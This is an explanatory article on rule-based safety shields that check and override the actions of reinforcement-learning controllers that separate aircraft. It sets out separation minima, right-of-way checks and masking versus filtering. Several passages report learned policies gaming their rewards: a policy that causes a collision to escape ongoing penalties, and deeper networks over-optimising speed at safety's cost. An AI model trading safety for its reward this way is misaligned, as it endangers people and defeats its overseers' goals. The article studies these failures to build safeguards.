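# Rule-based safety shields for reinforcement-learning agents in air traffic conflict resolution

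## What problem does a safety shield solve in air traffic control?

A safety shield is software that sits between a trained controller and the aircraft it steers. It checks each action the controller proposes and blocks or replaces any that would break a rule. In air traffic research, the controller is usually a neural network that has learned by trial and error in a simulator to keep aircraft apart by changing their speed, heading or altitude. Such networks can perform very well on average, but their training does not guarantee that they will always keep the minimum distance or give way when they should, and a single failure can cause a collision. A shield is meant to enforce these rules when the network would otherwise break them.

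Nearly all the evidence comes from simulation, and much of it concerns drones and air taxis, not airliners.

### How aircraft stay apart

In 2003, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for civil aviation, presented a conference with a global operational concept that divides the work of keeping aircraft apart into three layers. Strategic conflict management happens mostly before departure. Planners shape the airspace, adjust schedules and hold flights on the ground so that too many aircraft do not reach the same point together. Separation provision is the tactical work of keeping airborne aircraft at least a required distance from each other and from other hazards. Whoever is responsible detects a developing problem, works out a solution, communicates it and checks that it keeps working. Collision avoidance takes over when separation has already failed.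 On airliners, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) does this by issuing instructions to climb or descend.

Collision avoidance is the last layer of safety in air traffic control, a backup for when the other layers fail. ICAO's *The Role of Collision Avoidance in Future ATM Systems* (2003) explains that any method of separation can fail, so collision avoidance must work independently of it, and the safety calculation for separation must not include the benefit of collision avoidance. Some research on learned controllers does include it, so a policy may appear to meet a safety target that it would miss on its own.

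Most of that research focuses on separation provision, which people still carry out. *The Viability of Digital Flight, Part 2*, a NASA memorandum (Wing, Lacher and colleagues, 2025), describes the present arrangements. Pilots flying under visual rules look out of the window and use their own judgement to stay "well clear" of other traffic. Controllers separate aircraft flying under instrument rules and are responsible for maintaining fixed numerical minima. Current regulations give operators no basis for handing the task to automation.

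The largest current AI project of the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) works in the planning layer. In September 2026, the agency launched SMART, an $875 million tool that adjusts flight schedules to reduce congestion, beginning with three airports around Washington, according to WWNO's *Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace* (2026). In KUNR's *Do AI and air traffic control mix?* (2026), the head of the company that builds SMART stressed that human controllers will continue to keep planes separated.

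A *conflict* is a prediction that two aircraft will lose separation if neither changes course, speed or level. A *loss of separation* occurs when two aircraft are closer than the separation minimum both horizontally and vertically. A conflict does no harm if it is resolved before then. Ribeiro (2023), in *Conflict Resolution at High Traffic Densities with Reinforcement Learning*, represents the horizontal minimum as a circle around each aircraft, called its protected zone, which other traffic must not enter. The *ownship* is the aircraft whose action is being decided, and an *intruder* is any other aircraft that may come too close to it.

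A *near mid-air collision* (NMAC) is a much closer approach than a loss of separation, but its definition varies, so NMAC counts from different studies are not directly comparable. The FAA's *ENR 1.14 Air Traffic Incidents* defines it as an incident in which a collision was possible because two aircraft came within 500 feet (152 metres) of each other, or in which a crew reported that a collision hazard existed. Chen, Evans and colleagues simulate air taxis flying at one altitude in *Integrated Conflict Management for UAM with Strategic Demand Capacity Balancing* and use a horizontal distance of 150 metres. Sharifi, Kim and colleagues (2026) simulate delivery drones over a suburb of Dallas in *Separation Assurance between Heterogeneous Fleets of Small Unmanned Aerial Systems* and use 100 metres.

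### How a network learns to separate traffic

At each step, a reinforcement-learning agent receives an observation, picks an action and receives a numerical reward. Training adjusts the agent to increase its total future reward, usually with a discount that makes distant rewards count for less. The agent picks actions using a *policy*, which Razzaghi, Tabrizian and colleagues (2022) define in *A Survey on Reinforcement Learning in Aviation Applications* as a mapping from the agent's state to a probability for each available action.

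An aircraft's observation typically includes its speed and heading, the distance to its next waypoint, and the position and motion of nearby traffic. The actions are small changes, such as speeding up by five knots, turning ten degrees left or climbing one level. The reward is the sum of several terms. Sharifi and colleagues use five, covering unsafe proximity, speeds near the aircraft's limits, abrupt speed changes, arrival at the destination and time spent in the air.

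Marc Brittain and Peng Wei's early work set the pattern for later studies. In *Online Action-Stacking Improves Reinforcement Learning Performance for Air Traffic Control*, Carvell, De Ath and colleagues (2026) count it among the first of the current wave. Brittain and Wei's aircraft all flew at the same level along fixed routes, and the policy could only speed them up, slow them down or hold their speed to keep them three nautical miles apart at merges and crossings. They later changed the network so that it could take in a varying number of intruders. Carvell and colleagues, from the British air traffic provider NATS, the University of Exeter and the Alan Turing Institute, regard such restricted set-ups as typical of the field and some way from a controller's real job. That job includes managing climbs and descents, and controllers do it better when they give as few instructions as possible.

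A common training algorithm is Proximal Policy Optimisation (PPO). It trains a second function next to the policy, the critic, which predicts how much reward should follow from a given situation. After a batch of simulated flights, PPO compares what actually happened with the critic's prediction. The difference is the advantage, $\hat{A}_t$: positive if the action turned out better than expected, negative if worse. PPO then changes the policy's parameters $w$ to maximise

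$$\hat{\mathbb{E}}\big[\min\big(r_t(w)\,\hat{A}_t,\ \text{clip}(r_t(w),\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}_t\big)\big]$$

where $r_t(w)$ is the probability of the action under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one, and $\epsilon$ is commonly 0.2. If accelerating in some situation paid off, PPO makes accelerating there more likely, but gains nothing from raising its probability by more than 20 per cent in one update. The small steps keep training stable. The whole procedure is a climb towards higher average reward, and the formula has no place for an action that is simply forbidden.

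Training happens in a simulator, very often BlueSky, an open-source program that runs large amounts of traffic faster than real time. Every aircraft is an agent, but researchers usually train one network and give each aircraft a copy. Chen and colleagues argue that a common policy helps prevent conflicts because every aircraft follows the same logic. Sharifi and colleagues share a policy only within each company's fleet, because rival operators would want to keep their policies private.

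Two aircraft that share a policy see mirror images of the same situation as they approach a merge, and may both slow down. In Chen and colleagues' simplified version of the encounter, each aircraft receives a penalty of 1 if both make the same choice. If one accelerates while the other slows, the penalties are 0 and 0.1. This gives two good solutions, but the aircraft have no way to choose between them. The team therefore let each aircraft consider only the traffic ahead of it, so that the one behind gives way. This limit on what the policy observes is in effect a right-of-way convention, and training converged faster with it.

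### An unshielded policy at work

In *Transformer-based Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Separation Assurance in Structured and Unstructured Airspaces*, Aziz and Wei (2026) trained a shared policy with no shield, so their results give a good picture of what learning achieves alone. Their aircraft are air taxis that can hover. Each one observes its own airspeed and how far that is from its preferred speed. For every intruder, it also observes the bearing, the relative motion, the distance to the edge of the protected zone and the distance to the NMAC boundary, which they set at 500 feet. The network is a transformer that treats each intruder roughly as a language model treats a word. Once a second, the policy adds five knots, subtracts five knots or holds the current speed.

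The reward depends on the situation:

- With no conflict predicted, the aircraft earns more the closer it flies to its desired speed.
- In a conflict, it pays a penalty that grows as the predicted loss of separation comes nearer in time. Once separation is lost, a further penalty grows as the gap shrinks towards 500 feet.
- In an NMAC, it pays 100 points and leaves the simulation.

Aziz and Wei trained the policy with PPO in BlueSky on about 75 days of simulated traffic, in which two routes crossed at random angles inside a circle with a radius of 30 nautical miles. They then tested it over 1,000 episodes, on that layout and on three that were not used in training, and averaged the results across three separately trained copies. The table gives the averages per episode for their best network, which has a single transformer layer. Time in loss of separation is summed over all pairs of aircraft,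 so it can exceed the length of a flight.

| Layout | Most aircraft | NMACs | Seconds in loss of separation | Time within 10 knots of desired speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two crossing routes (training) | 20 | 0.005 | 1,016 | 74% |
| Three routes merging | 20 | 0.001 | 30 | 71% |
| Merge followed by a four-way crossing | 20 | 0.000 | 97 | 65% |
| Random routes (unstructured) | 10 | 0.003 | 1,569 | 69% |

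The new network did well on near mid-air collisions (NMACs), averaging 0.002 per episode overall against 0.027 for an older attention-based design tested in the same way. It did less well at keeping aircraft separated. On random routes, with at most half as many aircraft, they spent about fifty times as long too close together as they did at a simple merge. Aziz and Wei attribute this largely to the policy being able to change only speed, which fits Ribeiro's observation that near head-on conflicts are practically impossible to resolve without a change of heading. The NMAC figure for random routes may also make the policy look safer than it is, because aircraft that had lost separation and could brake to a stop were allowed to leave the simulation early. This was allowed because some of the layouts had no solution except for every aircraft to hover.

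### Why a penalty is not a rule

A policy trained on this reward maximises an expected total, so gains in one term can offset losses in another. If the penalty for an NMAC is 100 points, a one-in-a-thousand chance of an NMAC lowers the expected total by a tenth of a point. Suppose the speed term adds up to one point per second (an illustrative weight). Then an action that carries the extra risk breaks even if it brings the aircraft a tenth of the speed range closer to its desired speed for one second. Discounting shrinks the penalty further. Aziz and Wei use a factor of 0.99 per one-second step, so an NMAC five minutes ahead counts for about 5 points in the present decision instead of 100. A larger penalty increases the speed gain needed to offset a given risk, but a small enough risk can still be offset.

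Results from Aziz and Wei's deeper networks suggest how this can go wrong. At the merge followed by a crossing, with eleven or more aircraft, the three-layer version averaged 0.177 NMACs per episode, while the single-layer version had none. The three-layer version also stayed near its desired speed 60 per cent of the time, against 55 per cent for the single-layer version. Aziz and Wei suggest that the deeper networks may have over-optimised the speed reward, which they receive every second without a conflict, at the expense of avoiding the rarer conflict penalties. Their other explanation is that larger networks need more training. The three-layer network earned the lowest total reward in training, so it had not found a trade-off that increased total reward. Still, the same reward and training procedure produced policies with very different safety records.

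Chen and colleagues report that in heavy traffic, training can settle on a policy that keeps every aircraft holding in the air, or even on one that causes a collision to avoid further penalties. Their reward function could favour a collision because an NMAC carries a one-time penalty of 1 point and removes the aircraft, while flying just outside the 150-metre NMAC boundary carries a penalty of 0.07 points per four-second step. After a minute at that distance, the aircraft's total penalty is larger than the penalty for an NMAC.

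A policy can avoid every loss of separation and still behave in ways no controller would accept. Carvell and colleagues criticise an otherwise realistic earlier study for penalising only actual losses of separation. Under such a reward, an agent receives no penalty when two aircraft fly straight at each other and turn away at the last moment. Real controllers aim for each decision to leave aircraft on paths that stay separated even if no further instruction arrives, so a safe outcome alone is not enough.

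Low average violation rates are weaker evidence of safety than they look. If no violations occur in 1,000 independent episodes, the true rate could still be as high as about three per thousand, at 95 per cent confidence. Aviation requires much lower rates. Chen and colleagues adopt a target of 0.94 mid-air collisions per 100,000 flight hours, which would take over 300,000 simulated hours without a collision to demonstrate by counting. They instead estimate collisions from near mid-air collisions (NMACs). They multiply the NMAC count by about 0.005, the chance that an NMAC becomes a collision, and by another 0.005 to allow for ACAS X, a newer airborne collision avoidance system. One estimated collision therefore corresponds to some 40,000 NMACs, and a system could meet the target with an NMAC roughly every three flight hours. ICAO's scheme does not let separation provision take credit for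 collision avoidance systems such as ACAS X, and without that allowance every estimate would be 200 times higher.

Even by this generous measure, safety depended on how busy the airspace was. When at most seven flights were allowed through a bottleneck in each 200-second window, the learned policy had an estimated 0.66 collisions per 100,000 hours, which was below the target. The estimate rose to 3.70 at eight flights and 23.88 at nine. These are averages of only 30 runs per setting and they fluctuate, but noise is unlikely to explain such a large increase. Chen and colleagues propose delaying departures to keep traffic within what the policy can handle. This is sensible, but it doesn't establish what the policy will do if a dangerous encounter still occurs.

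One could also drop the network and use only rules, but the evidence on that is mixed. Ribeiro found in 2023 that reinforcement learning could not yet outperform geometric methods, which calculate an avoiding manoeuvre directly. These methods work extremely well for two aircraft. In dense traffic, however, each manoeuvre can cause new conflicts with nearby aircraft, and learning has the most to offer there. In Chen and colleagues' tests, the rule-based alternative met the target only up to four flights per window, though it was crude and only adjusted an aircraft's speed according to its distance from the one ahead. Sharifi and colleagues also report that their learned policies resolved conflicts better than two rule-based baselines. There is therefore a case for keeping the network but not letting it make the final decision.

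### What a shield adds

Ribeiro's thesis calls for safeguards against the unsafe actions that a learned method may produce in unfamiliar situations. One such safeguard is a shield, a separate layer that checks the policy's proposed actions and blocks or replaces unsafe ones. A *rule-based* shield checks them against explicit conditions that a person can read, such as a separation minimum or a right-of-way rule.

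The shields discussed here act *at inference time*, when a trained policy is in use and its parameters no longer change, so the policy does not learn from being overruled. Other layers added at this stage can serve other purposes. Carvell and colleagues built one that combines several small commands given in quick succession, such as three left turns of ten degrees, into the single thirty-degree instruction that a controller would give, without changing the underlying network.

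If the policy for one of Aziz and Wei's air taxis proposes to accelerate, a rule-based shield could project the paths of the taxi at its new speed and the other aircraft, then calculate how close they would come. If that distance is less than the separation minimum, the shield blocks the acceleration and substitutes a permitted action. The shield ignores the desired speed and the probability that the network gave to accelerating. Because the check either passes or fails, getting closer to the desired speed cannot compensate for insufficient separation. The shield operates within separation provision, while the aircraft are still properly separated. TCAS and its successors remain a separate system for when separation provision has failed.

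The reliability of the check depends on the accuracy of the positions it receives and the prediction it makes from them. A shield also cannot offer an action that the aircraft does not have. If two air taxis meet nearly head-on and can change only their speed, then speeding up, slowing down and keeping the same speed may all lead to a loss of separation, in which case a shield that blocks every unsafe action would leave none available.

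## Which aviation rules can be turned into checks?

A rule can serve as a check if a computer can use the data it receives to decide whether a proposed action complies. Minimum distances meet this condition. Right-of-way rules meet it only after someone has replaced phrases such as "approximately head-on" with numbers. Some provisions cannot be turned into checks because they leave the decision to a controller or pilot.

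### Who has to follow which rule

Separation minima bind controllers. In the United States they are part of FAA Order JO 7110.65, the rule book for air traffic controllers. In *Section 1. Introduction*, the FAA tells controllers to use their best judgement in situations the order does not cover. The international counterpart is ICAO's Doc 4444, a set of procedures.

Right-of-way rules apply to pilots. ICAO publishes them in Annex 2 to the Chicago Convention, the treaty behind international civil aviation, and the European Union has nearly the same text in its Standardised European Rules of the Air. Pilots still have their duties when a controller is involved. According to CFI Notebook, a training site for flight instructors, US pilots must follow the regulations whatever procedure or minimum the controller applies.

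A learned policy is not exactly a controller or a pilot. If it runs on the ground and sends instructions to many aircraft, it does a controller's work, and the separation minimum is the natural rule. When each aircraft carries its own copy, the policy is closer to a pilot, and right of way applies. Aziz and Wei, Chen and colleagues, and Sharifi and colleagues all give each aircraft a copy of a policy but judge the result by a distance, which is the kind of rule that applies to controllers.

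### Separation minima

Controllers need to separate aircraft either vertically or horizontally, but not both at once. Airservices Australia, the national air traffic provider, requires 1,000 feet of vertical spacing between instrument flights up to 29,000 feet unless they are far enough apart horizontally. An action should therefore fail the check only if both distances would be too small at the same moment.

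The vertical minimum is the simpler of the two. The FAA's *Section 5. Altitude Assignment and Verification* sets it at 1,000 feet up to flight level 410 (roughly 41,000 feet) and generally 2,000 feet above that. The minimum is also 2,000 feet from flight level 290 upwards if either aircraft is not approved for the reduced 1,000-foot spacing.

For the horizontal minimum where controllers have radar or similar surveillance, ICAO's *Amendment No. 9 to the Procedures for Air Navigation Services* (2020) gives five nautical miles. National authorities may reduce this to three where the equipment is good enough, and to 2.5 between aircraft following each other on final approach. The FAA's *Section 5. Radar Separation* has many more cases, including these:

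| Situation | Minimum (nautical miles) | What a check needs besides positions |
|---|---|---|
| En route, below flight level 600 | 5 | Nothing |
| En route, at or above flight level 600 | 10 | Nothing |
| En route, up to flight level 230, in a designated area | 3 | Map of the area, state of the radar |
| Near an airport, single radar | 3 within 40 miles of the antenna, otherwise 5 | Location of the antenna |
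| Final approach, within 10 miles of the runway | 2.5 | Wake categories, average time that landing aircraft spend on the runway |
| Small aircraft landing behind a heavy one | 6 as the heavy one crosses the runway threshold | Weight classes |
| Near an airport, weight class missing from the display | 10 ahead and behind | The missing-data flag |
| Standard formation and another aircraft | Normal minimum plus 1 | Whether the target is a formation |

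Every row can be written as an if-then statement. Comparing the aircraft's separation with the minimum takes one line of code, and most of the work is in choosing the right minimum. For example, a shield that receives only positions and velocities cannot determine whether two landing aircraft need three miles of separation or six.

A single fixed distance would also block actions that controllers may allow. Near an airport, FAA controllers can stop applying the normal minimum once two aircraft on opposite courses have passed each other, or once one aircraft has crossed the other's projected course and the courses differ by at least 15 degrees (45 degrees with some radars). The targets on the display must not touch, and wake separation still applies. A fixed three-mile check would keep restricting both aircraft as they flew apart.

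The official separation minimums also depend on the surveillance equipment. ICAO measures the distance between position symbols on the controller's display, and requires the authority that sets the minimum to consider how accurately the surveillance system locates an aircraft. The designer of a drone shield that relies on satellite navigation therefore has to recalculate the position error before using the five-mile minimum or scaling it down.

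Controllers normally leave more than the minimum separation between aircraft. ICAO expects them to choose a spacing that accounts for relative headings and speeds, the limits of the surveillance system, their own workload and radio congestion, but it gives no formula for doing so. If a shield designer adds one mile to the minimum, the shield applies that same margin every time, whereas a controller would choose one for each situation.

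These rules change often enough that a shield needs maintenance. The latest change to the FAA's order is dated 9 July 2026, and the next edition takes effect on 24 December (FAA, 2026). In its *Explanation of Changes*, the agency lists the radar minima among the paragraphs it amended when it merged in a separate order on wake turbulence. ICAO (2025) set Amendment 13 to Doc 4444 to take effect on 27 November 2025, and ICAO scheduled an amendment to Annex 2 for 26 November 2026. Engineers can edit an explicit rule without retraining the network, but someone has to notice that the official rule has changed.

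### Predicting a loss of separation

A shield has to apply the minimum to future positions. Let $r$ be the intruder's horizontal position minus the ownship's, and $v$ the intruder's horizontal velocity minus the ownship's. If neither aircraft changes course or speed, their distance after $t$ seconds is $|r + vt|$. The square of that distance is

$$|r|^2 + 2t\,(r \cdot v) + t^2|v|^2,$$

which is smallest at the closest point of approach (CPA):

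$$t_{\text{CPA}} = -\frac{r \cdot v}{|v|^2}, \qquad d_{\text{CPA}} = |r + v\,t_{\text{CPA}}|.$$

The product $r \cdot v$ is negative while the aircraft are closing and positive while they are moving apart. *Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation* (Zongo and Wei, 2026) uses this sign for delivery drones. If the product is zero or positive, the closest approach is happening now or has already happened, so the check sets $t_{\text{CPA}}$ to zero and uses the present distance. It does the same if $v$ is zero, because the distance then stays constant.

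For aircraft at the same altitude, an action fails if $d_{\text{CPA}}$, the horizontal distance between them at the closest point of approach (CPA), is below the horizontal minimum $D$. If either aircraft is climbing or descending, checking only at the CPA is not enough, because they can lose separation before or after it. Suppose two aircraft pass three nautical miles apart at a relative speed of 480 knots, where the minima are five nautical miles horizontally and 1,000 feet vertically. They are less than five miles apart for 30 seconds on either side of the CPA. If one is 1,100 feet below the other at the CPA and climbing towards it at 1,500 feet per minute, a check at that moment passes. Four seconds later the vertical gap falls below 1,000 feet, and the aircraft lose separation for the next 26 seconds.

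A correct test compares two time intervals. The horizontal distance is below $D$ between the two solutions of

$$|v|^2t^2 + 2(r \cdot v)\,t + |r|^2 - D^2 = 0,$$

and if there are no real solutions, aircraft in relative motion never come that close. With a vertical gap $z$ that changes at a rate $w$, the vertical distance is below the minimum $H$ between $(-H-z)/w$ and $(H-z)/w$, taken in order of time. If $w$ is zero, it is either always or never below $H$. The check predicts a loss of separation if the intervals overlap at any time between now and a chosen look-ahead limit.

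The look-ahead limit is set separately from the separation minima. With a short limit, the check finds conflicts late, while a long limit assumes that aircraft will fly straight for longer than they may. If an intruder turns before the closest point of approach, the formula can predict a conflict that will not happen or miss one that will.

### Right of way

Annex 2 covers three basic encounters:

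- When two aircraft approach head-on or approximately so, each turns right.
- When two aircraft converge at about the same level, the one that has the other on its right gives way.
- When one aircraft overtakes another, it keeps clear by turning right. An aircraft counts as overtaking if it approaches from within 70 degrees of the other's tail.

The aircraft that gives way must not pass over, under or in front of the other unless it stays well clear. The aircraft with right of way must hold its heading and speed, although its pilot remains responsible for avoiding a collision.

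To test for "converging, with the intruder on the right", let $u_o$ and $u_i$ be arrows of length one along the ownship's and intruder's headings. Let $n_o$ be a similar arrow pointing to the ownship's right: if $u_o$ is $(a, b)$, with east first and north second, then $n_o$ is $(b, -a)$. The ownship has to give way if all of these hold:

1. The aircraft are converging at about the same level: $r \cdot v < 0$, $d_{\text{CPA}} < D_c$ and $|z| < H_c$.
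2. The intruder is on the right: $r \cdot n_o > 0$.
3. The encounter is not head-on: $u_o \cdot u_i > -\cos\varepsilon$.
4. Neither aircraft is overtaking: $r \cdot u_i \le |r|\cos 70°$ and $-r \cdot u_o \le |r|\cos 70°$.

Only the 70-degree figure comes from Annex 2. The designer must choose $D_c$ and $H_c$, which define "converging at about the same level", and $\varepsilon$, which sets how many degrees two courses can differ from exactly opposite and still count as head-on. Two shields with different values of $\varepsilon$ could classify the same encounter differently, so that one aircraft turns while the other holds its course.

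The right-of-way rule can also require both aircraft to give way. When crossing aircraft are on an exact collision course, only one has the other on its right, but each does when they are on nearly opposite courses and about to pass right side to right side. If both then turn right, they turn towards each other's path. The head-on rule produces the same turns. A shield therefore has to run the distance test on any manoeuvre the right-of-way rule produces.

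Giving way also has to become a condition on actions. One version requires the ownship to be behind the intruder at the closest point of approach (CPA), which is true if $(r + v\,t_{\text{CPA}}) \cdot u_i > 0$. For a drone that can change only its speed, this would typically rule out accelerating to pass in front of the intruder. If the drone has right of way, the rule forbids any speed change, even one that would increase the distance between the aircraft. If the other aircraft does not give way, holding speed may lead to a loss of separation. Annex 2 leaves the pilot to judge when to stop holding course and speed, so the designer must specify when the distance check overrides that duty.

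Several exceptions are easy to code but need data beyond the position and velocity used in the formulas above. Powered aircraft give way to gliders, airships and balloons wherever these appear, and aircraft that are landing or in an emergency have priority.

### Putting numbers on "well clear"

An uncrewed aircraft has nobody on board to judge by eye whether it is well clear of other traffic, so RTCA, a US standards organisation, replaced the judgement with numbers in DO-365, its standard for equipment that detects and avoids other aircraft. In its basic en-route definition, an uncrewed aircraft is no longer well clear if the altitude difference is below 450 feet, the predicted horizontal miss distance is below 4,000 feet and a measure of the remaining time, called modified tau, is at most 35 seconds. For closing aircraft more than 4,000 feet apart,

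$$\tau_{\text{mod}} = \frac{D^2 - |r|^2}{r \cdot v}, \qquad D = 4{,}000\ \text{feet}.$$

The time value counts as zero when the aircraft are within 4,000 feet of each other. In a direct approach, it lies between the time left until they are 4,000 feet apart and the time left until they meet. The boundary is therefore farther away when an intruder closes faster. At the same altitude, an intruder closing directly at 100 knots crosses it at about 1.3 nautical miles, and one at 300 knots crosses it at about 3.1.

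The criterion in DO-365 is as easy to compute as a separation minimum, but it has a narrower purpose. DO-365 is a standard for equipment makers, and pilots of crewed aircraft still use their own judgement. RTCA wrote it for uncrewed aircraft that share airspace with crewed traffic, not for delivery drones keeping clear of each other at low level.

### Limits on speed instructions

Many learned policies can change only an aircraft's speed, which controllers adjust under detailed limits. Under the FAA's *Section 7. Speed Adjustment*, controllers give speed instructions in steps of five knots. They may not give them to an aircraft in a holding pattern or in the last few miles before landing, and they need the pilot's consent at or above flight level 390. The lowest speed they should assign is 250 knots between 10,000 feet and flight level 280. For arriving jets below 10,000 feet, it is 210 knots,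 or 170 within 20 flying miles of the runway. These limits could all be encoded directly in an action mask, which rules out forbidden actions before the policy chooses.

Other parts could not be turned into checks. A final clause permits lower speeds "when operationally advantageous", so a controller can override the minimum speeds. The FAA also tells controllers to use as few speed changes as possible and to avoid alternately slowing an aircraft down and speeding it up. A designer could forbid reversals within, say, one minute, but would have to choose that limit because the FAA doesn't give one. Sharifi and colleagues discourage such changes through the reward instead. Their drones lose 0.00001 points for choosing a different action from the previous one, compared with 1 point for a near mid-air collision (NMAC).

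Pilots may also reject a speed below the minimum safe airspeed for their current operation, according to Angle of Attack's *AIM Decoded*, which reproduces FAA guidance for pilots. A shield therefore needs that minimum for each aircraft. It also needs a realistic model of acceleration, since the FAA reminds controllers that speed changes take time and distance. A check that applies the new speed instantly will overestimate the separation gained.

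### Thresholds chosen by researchers

Few of these official numbers appear in research on small drones. Zongo and Wei use a "separation standard" of 100 metres, taken from one of their earlier papers, and count any closer approach as an NMAC, so a loss of separation and an NMAC are the same event in their simulation. Sharifi and colleagues also use 100 metres for an NMAC, but set the loss of "well clear" at 500 metres. By comparison, RTCA's 4,000 feet is about 1,200 metres, and a controller's three nautical miles are about 5,600 metres.

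Smaller distances make sense for small, slow aircraft. Zongo and Wei's drones cruise at 20 metres per second, so two of them meeting head-on would close a 100-metre gap in 2.5 seconds. Two airliners closing at 900 knots take 20 seconds to cover five nautical miles. Even after allowing for speed, 100 metres is the thinner margin, although drones can also manoeuvre in less space. It may be adequate, but no aviation authority has set it as a separation minimum, so a shielded drone that "complies" in such a study has met only the researchers' threshold.

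### Learning rules from incidents

Writing checks by hand works only if the writers think of every dangerous situation. In *World2Rules*, Wang, Patrikar and Scherer (2026) instead tried to learn readable rules from records of airport traffic. They worked on runway incursions, in which an aircraft or vehicle is on a runway when it should not be.

The system learns rules from two kinds of evidence. Incident and crash reports supply examples of danger, and a language model converts them into logical facts such as "aircraft A is landing on runway R". Recorded tracks of routine traffic, drawn on airport images, supply examples of safe operation, and a model that reads images converts them into the same kind of facts. Both models may use only a small vocabulary of relations that experts have fixed in advance. A program then uses inductive logic programming to search for rules that match every dangerous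 example and none of the safe ones.

The models sometimes misread their sources, so the system filters their output. It pairs each report with a routine scene and discards the pair if no rule distinguishes the two. It then adds the remaining pairs one by one, keeping each only if a single set of rules can fit it and all the pairs already kept. If a pair does not fit, the system tries removing some of its examples before rejecting it. Finally, it drops any rule that explains fewer than a fifth as many dangerous examples as the best-supported rule.

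From 300 reports, this produced 15 rules. One of them reads, in simplified notation:

$$\text{danger}(A,B) \leftarrow \text{landing}(B,R) \wedge \text{crossing}(A,R)$$

Under one rule, aircraft A and B are in danger if B is landing on runway R while A is crossing it. Wang and colleagues tested the rules on 38 scenarios, 28 of them real, with 44 dangerous and 44 safe examples. The rules raised no false alarms and missed five of the 44 dangers, for an F1 score, which combines false alarms and misses, of 94.0 per cent. Rules that a language model wrote directly from the reports scored 70.4 per cent, and a single search without the step-by-step filtering scored 50.8 per cent. With only ten reports as evidence, the system caught just 16 of the 44 dangers.

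The researchers wrote a set of rules by hand in the same vocabulary, and these rules got every test example right. They were written to confirm that the vocabulary could describe the scenarios, so comparing them with the learned rules is not entirely fair. Still, the learned rules caught no danger in the test that the handwritten ones missed, and catching such dangers is the most useful thing learning could add. The researchers also labelled the test scenarios by hand, so the scores do not measure how the rules would perform on facts that a model had misread.

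The learned rules would need additions before a shield could use them. They describe a single moment, but ICAO's runway procedures depend on the order of events. For example, a landing aircraft normally may not cross the threshold until the preceding departure has passed the end of the runway or started a turn. Gadget's *AI tool takes on airport chaos* reports that the team intends to apply the rules to forecasts from a separate model of aircraft movement, which would add some of the missing information about timing. The rules also identify a dangerous pair without assigning either aircraft a duty to stop or give way.

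For now, the most plausible use of learned rules is to audit handwritten ones. Engineers could run both sets on the same incident records and look into every case that only the learned rules flag. They would still have to write the distances, time limits and duties themselves.

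## How does a shield change an agent's action?

A shield predicts the result of an action and checks it against the rules. If the action passes, the aircraft carries it out. If it fails, the shield removes it from the policy's options or replaces it with another action.

### One decision in a crossing encounter

A typical decision has six steps:

1. The policy reads its observation and gives each available action a score.
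2. For each action, the shield works out the ownship's new velocity and predicts the closest point of approach (CPA) to every nearby intruder.
3. The shield tests each prediction against the separation minimum, then against right of way and any other rules.
4. If the policy's preferred action passes, the aircraft flies it. If not, the aircraft flies a permitted one.
5. If no action passes, the shield takes a fallback action.
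6. At the next time step, the process starts again with new positions.

In this example, two airliners are flying at the same level, and their positions are given in nautical miles east and north. The ownship is at (0, 0), flying east at 480 knots. The intruder is at (40, −36), ahead and to the right, flying north at 480 knots. The separation minimum is five nautical miles. The shield assumes that the ownship changes speed or heading instantly and that the intruder keeps its speed and heading.

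| Action | CPA distance (nautical miles) | Ownship passes | Separation | Right of way | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold course and speed | 2.8 | Behind | Fails | Passes | Blocked |
| Accelerate to 510 knots | 1.2 | Behind | Fails | Passes | Blocked |
| Slow to 420 knots | 6.4 | Behind | Passes | Passes | Permitted |
| Turn right 20° | 12.1 | Behind | Passes | Passes | Permitted |
| Turn left 20° | 6.5 | In front | Passes | Fails | Blocked |

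Accelerating is the worst choice because the ownship is already set to pass behind the intruder, and arriving sooner would narrow the gap. The last three actions would all be allowed if separation were the only requirement. But the ownship must also give way because the intruder is converging from its right. This rules out the left turn, which would take the ownship across the front of the intruder.

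Whether the shield blocks the left turn depends on how the designer wrote the rule. Annex 2 lets the aircraft that gives way pass in front if it stays well clear. After the left turn, the ownship would cross the intruder's track about eight miles ahead of it, so a shield that defined "well clear" as five miles would have to permit the turn. The shield in this example uses a stricter rule that forbids passing in front at any distance.

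The shield must also use the aircraft's present courses to determine which one gives way. If it repeated the convergence test on the path after the left turn, it might classify aircraft passing 6.5 miles apart as not converging. The right-of-way rule would then no longer apply, and the shield would allow the left turn.

The figure for slowing down is slightly too high. An aircraft that loses half a knot per second needs two minutes to slow by 60 knots, and that delay reduces the CPA distance from 6.4 miles to 5.6. If slowing took nearly four minutes, the action would fail.

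### Masking, replacement and the nearest permitted action

Suppose the policy gives holding a probability of 50 per cent, accelerating 20, turning left 15, slowing down 10 and turning right 5, and the shield forbids the first three. An *action mask* sets their probabilities to zero before the policy chooses and rescales the rest, so slowing down rises to 67 per cent and turning right to 33. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) call this preemptive shielding in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*. The policy still makes the final choice, but the shield must check every action in advance and needs access to the policy's scores.

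An *action filter* checks the action after the policy has chosen it. In the crossing example, the policy proposes to hold, the check fails and the filter must replace the action. Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022) found in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* that filters in the literature usually either draw a permitted action at random or hand over to a failsafe controller. Alshiekh and colleagues suggest a third method, in which the policy ranks the actions and the shield takes the first one that passes. In this example, the shield would reject holding, accelerating and turning left, then slow the aircraft down.

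If a fixed policy always takes its highest-scoring action, a mask and a ranked filter give the same result. They can differ when the policy reports only one action, because the filter then has no access to the policy's second choice and must replace a blocked action with the designer's standard one, such as a right turn. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák et al., 2026) shows how to convert one design into the other. Listing every action that a filter would leave unchanged gives a mask, and adding a replacement rule to a mask gives a filter.

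A filter is usually easier to add to an existing policy than a mask. Alshiekh and colleagues point out that a filter works on a policy that has finished learning, without changing it. A filter also makes it easy to measure the override rate, the share of decisions in which the shield changes the action. To measure this rate with a mask, engineers have to record what the policy would have chosen without the mask.

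A filter can also pick the permitted action nearest to the proposed one, which Krasowski and colleagues call action projection. If the ownship could fly at any speed and the policy proposed 510 knots, the nearest permitted speed would be about 442 knots. At that speed the aircraft would pass exactly five miles apart, so even a small error in position or speed could cause a loss of separation. Projection often selects an action on the boundary of what a rule allows, so the designer needs to add a buffer to the minimum separation.

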